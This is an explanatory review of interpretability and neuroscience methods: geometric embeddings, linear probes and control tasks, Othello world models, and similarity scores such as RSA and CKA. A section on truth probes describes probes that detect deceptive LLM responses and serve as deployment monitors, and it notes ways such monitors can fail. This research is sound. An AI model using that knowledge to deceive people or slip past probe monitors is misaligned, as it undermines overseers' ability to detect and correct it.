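Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. They compared the predicted and real positions of the months of the year by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match. The average was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels. They also predicted positions for 24 musical chords from how often the chords occur near one another in Bach's chorales, and this prediction scored 0.98. For stars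 and other celestial objects, the theory predicts a pattern based on waves on a sphere, which they found in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined.

Given these results, a circle of months is weak evidence that a language model calculates with it, because a word-embedding model also has the circle but doesn't calculate anything about months. The circle still carries information about the calendar, and a language model might use it. Strictly speaking, the mathematical theory applies only to word embeddings. Language models adapt to context, and Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer, a change their theory doesn't explain.

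### Helices and the arithmetic of months

In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models represent numbers on a more complicated shape, a kind of helix that combines a steadily increasing component with several circles, which have periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 14 and 24 share a position because both end in 4, but the circle with period 100 separates them. When the researchers replaced activations with the values predicted by a fitted helix, the models could still do much of their addition. However, the researchers could not isolate the exact steps a model uses to turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

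Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B also uses this number system for months. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. It doesn't seem to move six steps around a circle of twelve.

The main evidence comes from copying part of the model's activations from one prompt into another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the copying never made it name a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers in the addition prompt, so at that stage the model had not yet reduced the sum to a number from 1 to 12.

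The timing fits this account too. The model combined its inputs at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. They traced the addition to 28 units in layer 18, which fall into clusters that each compute the sum for one period. This explains some of what the work on helices left open. However, they could change the model's answers through the periodic components alone only by making those components ten times as strong as usual, so other activity probably contributes.

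This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments of Engels and colleagues. Changing August to September on the circle would change the answer whether the model rotates around the circle or reads off the month's number and adds. The experiments show that the model uses the identity of the month. To show that it uses the circle's shape, a researcher would need to find the calculation itself moving around the circle, and that didn't happen in Llama-3.1-8B.

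### The gaps between the weekdays

A circle drawn through seven points includes all the positions between them, and those positions may not represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues claimed that the circles represent time as continuous, with early hours shifted towards the day before and late hours towards the day after. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this claim, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

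If the circle represented time continuously, each day would take up about 51 degrees and each hour about 2 degrees. A time near midnight should then lie about 26 degrees from the middle of its day. Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences that named a day and a clock time, and the largest shift they found was 6.3 degrees. The shifts were in the expected directions, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

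They then moved the activations along the circle in prompts where the model had to predict an hour, such as one about when a train leaves on Wednesday. Moving them halfway to the next day hardly changed the predicted hour. An equally large change outside the circle's plane, in the direction that separated late times from early ones, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as positions between the weekdays on the circle.

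Moving the activations around the circle at an early layer also affected the model in steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change in between. The same movement near the output had a smoother effect, which may explain why an earlier study found gradual changes in behaviour. The steps might arise simply because the names of days are separate words and the model has to choose between them. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those words from the model's output, the steps became smaller but did not disappear.

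The seven points can still preserve the order of the days, and which days are neighbours, even if the gaps between them have no meaning. These results therefore rule out the claim that the circle represents continuous time, but not the claim that it represents weekdays.

### Counting characters along a curve

For some curves in language models, there is better evidence that the model uses them. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model needs a count of the characters already on the line, but it receives tokens, not characters. They found that its activations for the character count lie along a rippled curve in a few dimensions. The model then compares the count with the line width and estimates how much room is left.

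The rippled shape alone could be misleading, since ripples often appear when the values in a series resemble their neighbours. But word statistics explain the count less easily than they explain the circle of months, because the count isn't a word that occurs near other words. The model has to compute it from the lengths of the tokens.

Gurnee's group also changed the activations along the curve, and the model's predictions about where to break the line changed as the account implied. They used the same account to construct sequences of characters that disrupted the count. These results are good evidence that the model uses positions on the curve, but weaker evidence about why the curve has that shape. The study covered a single model, so others may count differently.

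## Judging a variable read out by a probe

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies along a curve that researchers could plot and recognise. Most variables produce no such shape, so researchers often choose a variable first and then train a probe, a simple model that predicts the variable from the activity of a brain or network. Neuroscientists call this decoding. If the probe predicts well, the activity carries information about the variable, but the brain or network may not use that information.

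### Training and testing a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies the activity of each cell by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose two cells fire at about 30 and 20 spikes per second when an animal sees a face, and at about 20 and 30 when it sees a house. With weights of 1 and −1, the total is about 10 for a face and −10 for a house, so a threshold of 0 separates them. Training the probe means adjusting the weights until as many totals as possible fall on the correct side of the threshold.

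The researcher has to test the probe on new trials, because a linear probe with enough inputs can fit any set of labels. With 200 noisy cells and 100 trials, some set of weights will almost always sort the trials perfectly, even if the researcher labelled them by tossing a coin. On new trials, that probe would be right only about half the time. In cross-validation, the researcher divides the trials into, say, five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until the probe has been tested on every part.

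If a probe predicts a variable above chance on new trials, the activity is sensitive to that variable. Pohl and colleagues note that the probe's accuracy gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, since a different probe might extract more information. A researcher therefore can't conclude that a region carries more information about shape than about colour just because a linear probe predicted shape better.

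The probe's weights come from the experimenter's training procedure, and later cells don't have to use them. If a later cell adds the two rates instead of subtracting one from the other, its input is 50 for both a face and a house, so it can't distinguish them even though the probe does so perfectly.

### The decoder's dictum

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the principle that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. The usual argument for the dictum is that a neuron can respond to a weighted sum of its inputs, which is also what a linear probe computes, so a single neuron should be able to read any information that a linear probe can. Defenders of the dictum reject powerful nonlinear probes because those might extract information that the brain could not.

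Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear probes are "informationally greedy" too, because they use any difference between the conditions. In one brain-scanning study, a probe decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex (V1) and 65% from V5/MT+, an area that specialises in motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ respond selectively to direction, compared with fewer than half in V1, so the probe was more accurate in the less specialised area. A probe's failure can also mislead. Researchers could not decode the identity of faces from scans of some face-selective areas in macaques, although recordings from single cells showed that those areas carry it strongly.

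These examples come from brain scans. Each measurement combines signals from many cells, and no brain cell receives that combined signal as input. The dictum is more plausible for an artificial network, where the next layer receives roughly the same activations as the probe and computes weighted sums of them, but its weights may differ from the probe's.

Linking the decoded information to behaviour provides better evidence. In 2007 Mark Williams and colleagues found that they could decode the category of a shape from both early visual areas and the later lateral occipital complex. The later area was the only one where they could decode the category when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. Ritchie and colleagues consider such a link useful but insufficient, because a region could carry information that correlates with behaviour in a format that the brain doesn't use.

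They prefer tests in which a psychological model predicts behaviour from the arrangement of the activity patterns. For example, if people categorise objects by comparing them with a boundary, they should respond faster to objects further from it. Thomas Carlson, J. Brendan Ritchie and colleagues measured how far each object's activity pattern lay from a probe's boundary, and found that people responded faster when the distance was greater. This result is harder to attribute to a greedy probe than accuracy alone would be, though a region that merely receives a copy of the relevant signal might also pass the test.

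### How a scanner can pick up orientation

In V1, cells that prefer similar orientations lie together in columns. Each voxel (a block of tissue the scanner measures as one unit) in an ordinary scan is more than 2 millimetres across, too large to resolve the columns. Yet in 2005 two groups showed that a probe could decode the tilt of a striped pattern from such scans.

One explanation is that a voxel may, by chance, contain slightly more cells that prefer one orientation than another. Each voxel's bias would be weak, but a probe could combine the biases of hundreds of voxels. In *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011) proposed a different source. They found a much coarser map of orientation preference, aligned with the map of directions around the centre of gaze. For instance, tissue that responds to places directly above the centre of gaze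 tends to respond slightly more to vertical lines.

Carlson (2014) suggested in *Orientation Decoding in Human Visual Cortex* that the edges of the pattern could be another source. Vertical stripes in a round window end at the top and bottom but run alongside the edge at the left and right, while horizontal stripes do the opposite. A patch of cortex that responds to the top of the window could therefore respond differently to the two patterns, even if it contained equal numbers of cells tuned to each orientation.

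In *Edge-Related Activity Is Not Necessary to Explain Orientation Decoding*, Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues (2017) concluded that orientation decoding did not depend on the edges. In *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017) argued that scans are sensitive to some finer patterns. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* accepted that common decoding methods mainly pick up edge effects, but found a coarse preference for orientation using natural scenes, which avoid the problem of a patterned window. Higher resolution has not settled the question. In *Orientation columns in V1 cannot be detected with fMRI*, Olman (2025) reported that even 0.6-millimetre voxels did not reveal the columns.

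V1 represents orientation, but researchers know this mainly from single-cell recordings. The scans would have given a similar result if the probe had relied entirely on edges. In a region where nobody has recorded from single cells, a researcher who got the same decoding accuracy would have no independent way to tell whether the region represented orientation or the probe had relied entirely on edges.

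### Held-out conditions and untrained networks

Testing on new trials doesn't remove a confound present in all the trials. Suppose every face picture in an experiment is brighter than every house picture. A probe that reads only brightness will do well in training and in cross-validation. The researcher can expose the problem by testing the same probe on dark faces and bright houses. A probe that relies on brightness will be wrong nearly every time, while one that relies on features of faces will still be right. If accuracy falls to about chance, the probe may have used both.

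Researchers can also compare an artificial network with a copy that has random weights. Random weights scramble the input but usually don't destroy the information in it, so the probe may be able to learn the variable from the scrambled input on its own. If the probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and 78% on the untrained one, training the network has added very little that the probe can detect.

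### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) investigated how much of a probe's success came from the probe itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that produces a list of numbers for each word in a sentence. Their probes used these numbers to predict the word's part of speech, choosing from 45 labels. A probe could do this by picking up grammatical information, or just by recognising each word and memorising its usual label.

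To measure memorisation, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. If "walk" received the label for an adverb, it kept that label every time it appeared. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict the random labels. The labels in this control task don't depend on grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

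| Probe for part of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was far better at memorising arbitrary labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo makes grammatical information easy to read. A second task was to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically. A nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

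Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which would help with both tasks.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need controls but objected to this control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's label, so the task isn't much like the real one. They also argued that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can find, because a less accurate one underestimates the information.

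This disagreement is partly about what a probe is for. Pohl and colleagues distinguish between using a decoder to measure a statistical relation and using it to model how the brain reads the signal. A powerful probe suits the first purpose. For the second, the probe should be no more powerful than the later stages it models, and selectivity helps to check this.

A control task can also give a misleading result. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a language model itself as part of the probe. This probe scored 74.48% on the control task's random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, so it seemed less selective than its rivals, though other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations that make each word's identity easy to read help the probe to memorise the labels.

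*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to calculate this is to train a probe on a small part of the data, count the bits needed to correct its predictions for the next part, add that part to the training data and repeat. A correction takes 1 bit if the probe gave the correct label a probability of 0.5, and about 0.014 bits if it gave 0.99. If two probes reach the same accuracy, the one that gets there with fewer examples will need fewer bits in total.

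Control tasks have since become a standard tool. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's original method, while other papers design controls to test for a specific suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe might predict success from a state's position alone. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at that position. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat the shuffled control, so they could distinguish successful from unsuccessful states even at the same position.

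*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. This is reasonable if "encodes" means that the information is available in the activations, but a highly selective probe could still read information the network ignores.

### Information that the task does not require

Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy tested this possibility in 2021. They trained networks to judge the relation between two sentences, such as whether the first implies or contradicts the second. In some versions of the training data, a grammatical property such as tense had the same value in every example, so it could not help the network choose an answer. Probes could still decode the property from the trained networks well above chance.

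Much of the information came from the networks' input word embeddings, which had been trained earlier on other text and already distinguished "walks" from "walked". In artificial tasks, the researchers found that a network could carry a property even when it varied randomly and had no relation to the answer. The training data ruled out any need for tense in the task, though a researcher who found tense in such a network might assume that the network needed it.

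This result shows that researchers can't tell from a probe's accuracy which decodable properties matter, even when the probe is linear and tested on new data, though some of those properties may still matter.

### The Othello network

Othello let researchers study a network that had a known world to represent. Two players take turns placing black and white pieces on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's pieces in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped pieces change colour. A piece can therefore change colour many times.

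Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network had to predict a legal next move. It was not given the rules, the board or the colours of the pieces. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. They also trained a network without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible. Its error rate on games it hadn't seen was still 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain its success.

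They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% in the best layer, compared with more than 25% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the variable. They asked whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. A linear probe could then classify up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white.

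The two descriptions contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't easily convert one into the other.

| Whose turn | Owner of the piece | Colour of the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

Suppose the network has one number that is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another that is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The piece is black when the product of the two numbers is 1. A linear probe can add these numbers but not multiply them, so it can't get all four cases right. A nonlinear probe can multiply them. At least part of the nonlinearity that Li and colleagues found may therefore have come from their probe having to convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

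The poor linear scores fit this account. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every piece would be right on that 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or about 76%. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe for colour scored about the same.

Tracking "mine" and "yours" suits the network's task because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's pieces, whatever their colour, so the network can use the same rule on every turn. Nanda and colleagues warn that choosing the variable that seems natural to a person risks "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network. They also imagine a neuron whose activity is the square of a distance. Someone looking for distance would call this a nonlinear representation, but if the network calculates gravity, the square of the distance may be the quantity it needs.

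Both groups then changed the activations to see whether the network used them. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe reported that one square had changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors with the activations unchanged and 0.12 after the adjustment. Across another 1,000 positions that could never occur in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

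Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a multiple of one of their probe's directions to the activations. The average number of errors was 0.10 when they changed a piece's owner, compared with 2.72 without the change, and 0.02 when they erased a piece, compared with 2.73. Adding the "mine" direction makes a piece black on Black's turn and white on White's, so this is good evidence that the network uses ownership, not just colour. On a single turn, editing ownership would have the same effect as editing colour.

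The probe accuracies need careful reading because they are averages over squares. Nanda and colleagues found an accuracy of 90.9% at the earliest stage they probed, which means about six wrong squares on a board of 64. An accuracy of 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four boards. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for ownership succeeds even in a one-layer network, so some of the accuracy may need little computation.

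The two papers also report different baselines for untrained networks. Li and colleagues' linear probes were 71 to 73% accurate on an untrained network, while Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37%. The lower figure doesn't look like a fair baseline, since always answering "empty" would score about 53%. The results of editing the activations don't depend on this comparison.

The network also chooses some moves without first working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Fewer empty squares remain by then, and more of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a simpler rule. Changing the board still affected its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and a simpler rule. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025)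 found that other language models also predicted the next move well after training on many games.

### Probes for truth and belief

A probe that could identify what a language model treats as true would be useful for detecting lies. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark recorded the activations of Llama models processing simple statements about subjects such as cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. In the larger models, true and false statements separated along a line, and probes trained on one subject often worked on others. By moving the activations along the direction they had found, they could make the model treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false.

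They also considered whether the probes might be detecting how probable the text was. "Paris is in France" is both truer and more likely to appear in text than "Paris is in Japan", but "Paris is not in Japan" is true and unlikely to appear. Statements with "not" therefore help to distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects probability, much as dark faces help to distinguish a response to faces from a response to brightness.

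Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann were more pessimistic the same year about two earlier methods. One trained a probe on statements that people had labelled true or false, and the probe did badly when they tested it on negated statements. The other used no labels and looked for a direction that gave a statement and its negation probabilities that added up to 1, with one of them close to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that a probe could meet this condition by detecting popular belief instead of truth, because if most people believe a statement, they probably don't believe its negation.

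They objected that these probes hadn't identified beliefs in language models. They didn't claim that language models cannot have beliefs. A model that predicts text might well benefit from keeping track of what is true.

In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained why probes fail on negated statements. They found that truth affects activations along two directions, and that the effect along one of them reverses when the statement contains "not". In an invented example, the effect that reverses is twice as strong as the other.

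| Statement | First direction | Second direction | Score of a probe trained without negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| False | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| True, with "not" | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| False, with "not" | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The probe gives the first direction a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, because both help to separate the statements it was trained on. It then gets every negated statement wrong. If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the second direction no longer helps, and a probe that uses only the first gets all four right. Bürger and colleagues reported about 94% accuracy with a probe that accounted for both directions.

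This answers much of the objection about negation, at least for simple statements, but the conceptual objection remains. The researchers labeled statements by whether they are true, not by whether the model takes them to be true. If a probe gives a high score to a popular misconception, it may be detecting popular belief, or it may be correctly detecting that the model shares the misconception. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed that a representation of belief should be accurate, coherent across related statements, uniform across subjects and used by the model. Marks and Tegmark's intervention bears on whether the model uses the representation, but it doesn't show that the direction represents truth rather than a property that usually accompanies it.

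Researchers have since tested probes on longer and more realistic deception. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests of Llama 3.3 70B, but they did not consider it reliable enough to defend against deception. Later that year, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued that researchers lack good examples for testing such probes, because they can't label a response as deceptive without knowing what the model believes and intends. A false statement could be a lie, a mistake or part of a role the model is playing.

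Developers can also use a probe as a monitor without establishing what it represents. In January 2026 János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes for detecting misuse of Gemini, and said their findings had informed the deployment of such probes. A monitor only needs to predict the behaviour it is meant to catch, so it can work even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. But it has to keep working when the inputs change, and Kramár's group found that probes developed on short inputs often performed poorly on long ones. A probe that relies on something that usually accompanies deception could also fail without warning when the inputs change.

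### Why simple features are easier to find

Even a good probe may find the easiest variables and miss others that matter just as much. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, trained networks to compute several features of their inputs at once, such as the value of a single input or whether two inputs differed. Even when a network had learned two features equally well, the simpler one tended to account for more of the variation in its activations. Features that the network learned earlier, or that occurred more often in the training data, also tended to account for more.

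A weak signal can have as much influence as a strong one because later layers can give it more weight. Suppose a simple feature switches one activation between −3 and 3, while a complex feature switches another between −1 and 1. If the next layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 3, the two have equal effects on the output. But the simple feature has a variance of 9 and the complex one a variance of 1, so principal component analysis would attribute 90% of the variance to the simple feature. The participation ratio would be about 1.2, although the network uses two features.

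When measurements are noisy, the difference also affects a probe's accuracy. If the recording adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each activation, a linear probe would identify the simple feature's value about 93% of the time and the complex feature's value only about 69% of the time. These scores reflect the strength of each signal, not how much each feature matters to the output.

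Lampinen and colleagues don't have a complete explanation for the bias, but the order of learning is probably part of it. A network usually learns simple features first, so those features can shape the activations before it learns the complex ones. Complexity also matters because a feature that depends on combinations of inputs may need several patterns of activity to compute, and the activations may not vary much along any single direction.

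*Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on the features that are easiest to detect. These features are often real causes of the network's behaviour, so the analysis has some value. But a network that computes both a simple and a complex feature can look very similar to one that computes only the simple feature, and a researcher may miss the difference unless they know which complex feature to look for.

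The group's most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a method for calculating on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use a variable in every step of a calculation and give the correct answer, while a simple probe of its internal states found no trace of the variable.

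## Judging a similarity score between two systems

A probe can only find a variable that the researcher has thought of. Researchers can instead compare two systems directly, such as a monkey's brain and a network trained to recognise objects, by scoring how similarly they respond to the same stimuli. But two systems can get a high score while responding to different features of the stimuli, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the network represents objects as the brain does.

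### Correlating two tables of distances

In 1970 Shepard and Chipman tested their idea of second-order isomorphism by asking people to judge how similar 15 US states were in shape, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgements agreed closely, which suggested that people's thoughts of the states were related to one another much as the outlines were.

In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues applied the idea to neural activity in a method they called representational similarity analysis (RSA). A scan of a person's brain gives a value for each voxel and a recording from a monkey gives a firing rate for each cell, but nobody knows which voxel should be paired with which cell. RSA can compare the two systems without such a pairing. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems and, within each system, measures the distance between the activity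 patterns for every pair of stimuli. This gives one table of distances per system, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two tables.

Kriegeskorte's group used 92 images to compare the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of object recognition, in people and monkeys. Each table contained 4,186 distances, one for each pair of images, and the human and monkey tables matched well. In both species, the distances between animate and inanimate things were larger than those between narrower categories, such as human faces and human bodies.

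### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers who compare artificial networks often use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X is a table of the first system's activity, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and with each unit's average subtracted. Y is the same kind of table for the second system. Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a unit in one system varies with a unit in the other, and there is one entry for every such pair. The bars mean the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. If each system has only one unit, the score is the squared correlation between the two units.

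RSA, CKA and linear regression all ignore some differences between systems. The regression predicts each unit of one system from a weighted sum of the other's units. The table applies when RSA uses straight-line distances and the regression has no penalty for large weights.

| Change to one system's activity | RSA score | Linear CKA | Regression from that system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Same | Same | Same |
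| Rotating the whole cloud of activity patterns | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying all activity by the same number | Same | Same | Same |
| Doubling the activity of one unit | Usually changes | Usually changes | Same |

Versions of RSA differ in which changes affect the score. If the researcher correlates the ranks of the distances instead of their sizes, any change that keeps the distances in the same order leaves the score the same.

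CKA has passed at least one useful test. If researchers train the same kind of network twice from different random starting weights, the third layer of one should resemble the third layer of the other more than its seventh. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), linear CKA reliably matches the corresponding layers, while several other measures do not.

### When two features of the stimuli go together

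Suppose one system responds only to whether an object is an animal or a tool, and another responds only to whether it is round or long. A researcher shows both systems two round animals and two long tools. In each system, the two animals produce the same activity, the two tools produce the same activity, and the distance between the animal activity and the tool activity is 1. The two systems therefore have identical distance tables, which correlate at 1.

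Now suppose the researcher shows one stimulus of each combination.

| Pair of stimuli | Distance in the category system | Distance in the shape system |
|---|---|---|
| Round animal, long animal | 0 | 1 |
| Round tool, long tool | 0 | 1 |
| Round animal, round tool | 1 | 0 |
| Long animal, long tool | 1 | 0 |
| Round animal, long tool | 1 | 1 |
| Long animal, round tool | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is −0.5, although neither system has changed. It is negative rather than zero because two different stimuli that share a category can't also share a shape. With two stimuli for each combination of category and shape, some pairs share both, and the correlation rises to about −0.17. Linear CKA is 1 for the first set of stimuli and 0 for the second. So we can't interpret a score without knowing the stimuli, and a score of zero means different things for different measures.

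Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) began *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* with two simple systems whose formulas they knew. In one, the similarity of two stimuli depended on the distance between them, and in the other it depended on the angle between their directions from the origin. When the stimuli formed clusters around the points (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters were far apart and lay in different directions, and the two systems' tables of similarities were highly correlated. When the clusters were around (1, 1) and (8, 8), they were just as far apart but lay in the same direction, and the correlation was low. They call the high correlation between different systems a mimic effect and its change between sets of stimuli a modulation effect.

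Their next experiment used networks that sorted photographs into ten categories. They trained one network on ordinary photographs. For the second, they added a single pixel to each photograph, and the pixel's position identified the photograph's category. They chose the positions so that the distances between them correlated at over 0.90 with the distances between categories in the first network. The second network learned to rely on the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly with it and near chance without it.

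On photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances, though those networks also classified perfectly. All the scores were low on photographs without the pixel. A researcher who tested only the first pair of networks, and only on photographs with the pixel, would have concluded that a network that relies on one pixel represents objects much as an ordinary network does.

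Dujmović and colleagues then compared networks with recordings of monkey IT cortex responding to 3,200 images in eight categories. They trained networks on copies of the images with a small white patch whose position matched the monkeys' distance table. These networks matched the monkey data as well as a network trained on ordinary images did. In a final study, they placed the patch without using brain data, following an obvious hierarchy in which the animate categories were closer to one another than to the inanimate ones. Networks that relied on this patch matched human IT cortex as well as an ordinary network did, while networks trained with random patch positions matched it less well.

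The last result is the most worrying, because many features of real photographs probably follow the same hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so two systems could have similar distance tables even if one relies on shape and the other on texture.

But in these comparisons, unlike in an ordinary experiment, the monkeys and people had seen the original images, while the networks that scored well were given images with an added patch or pixel. When the researchers gave the networks the original images, the scores were low, so RSA scores did reflect the difference when both systems saw the same thing. The comparison between two artificial networks doesn't have this weakness, because both were given images with the pixel and the ordinary one ignored it. Dujmović and colleagues also acknowledge that they inserted the confounds themselves, so their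 results don't show that confounds explain any published match.

### The same function with different internal distances

A low score can also mislead. Suppose a network has two hidden units, one that is 1 for animals and −1 for tools, and another that is 1 for round things and −1 for long ones. The network outputs their sum. If we multiply the first unit's activity by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the output stays the same for every stimulus. But the distance between an animal and a tool of the same shape grows from 2 to 20. With one stimulus for each of the four combinations, the old and new distance tables correlate at only about 0.5, and linear CKA is about 0.71.

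In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found that a linear network with one hidden layer can compute the same function with almost any internal arrangement that keeps the information the output needs. The same hidden activity can also support different functions if later weights differ. To illustrate the first point, they adjusted a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits until its hidden activity, plotted as an image, looked like two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

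Separately trained networks often have similar arrangements, even though the arrangement is so free. Braun and colleagues suggest that this is because some arrangements tolerate errors in the weights better than others. An error of 0.1 in the first unit's outgoing weight changes the output by 1 in the rescaled network, but by only 0.1 in the original. For their linear networks, they proved that minimising the damage from such errors forces the distances to follow the structure of the task. Tolerating noise in the input does not force this, and neither does performing well on new data. A high score between two systems might therefore reflect a shared need for robust connections as well as a shared function. It is a separate question whether brains face the same pressure and respond to it in the same way.

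### What moves a score

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. Suppose a system carries two uncorrelated features with variances of 9 and 1. A second system that copies only the first feature has a CKA of 0.99 with the original, while one that copies only the second has a CKA of 0.11. Like a probe, CKA may therefore mostly pick up simple features, which tend to have more variance than complex ones even when both matter equally to the output.

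One extreme stimulus can also dominate the score. Two unrelated systems with one unit each will have an average CKA of about 0.01 over 100 stimuli. If one stimulus raises the activity of both units by 30 standard deviations, CKA rises to about 0.8, even though the units' responses to the other 99 stimuli are still unrelated. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues analysed this kind of sensitivity in 2022 and showed that moving a subset of the activity patterns can change CKA greatly even if a linear probe could separate the categories as well as before. They also altered networks to produce very different CKA values with little change in the networks' behaviour.

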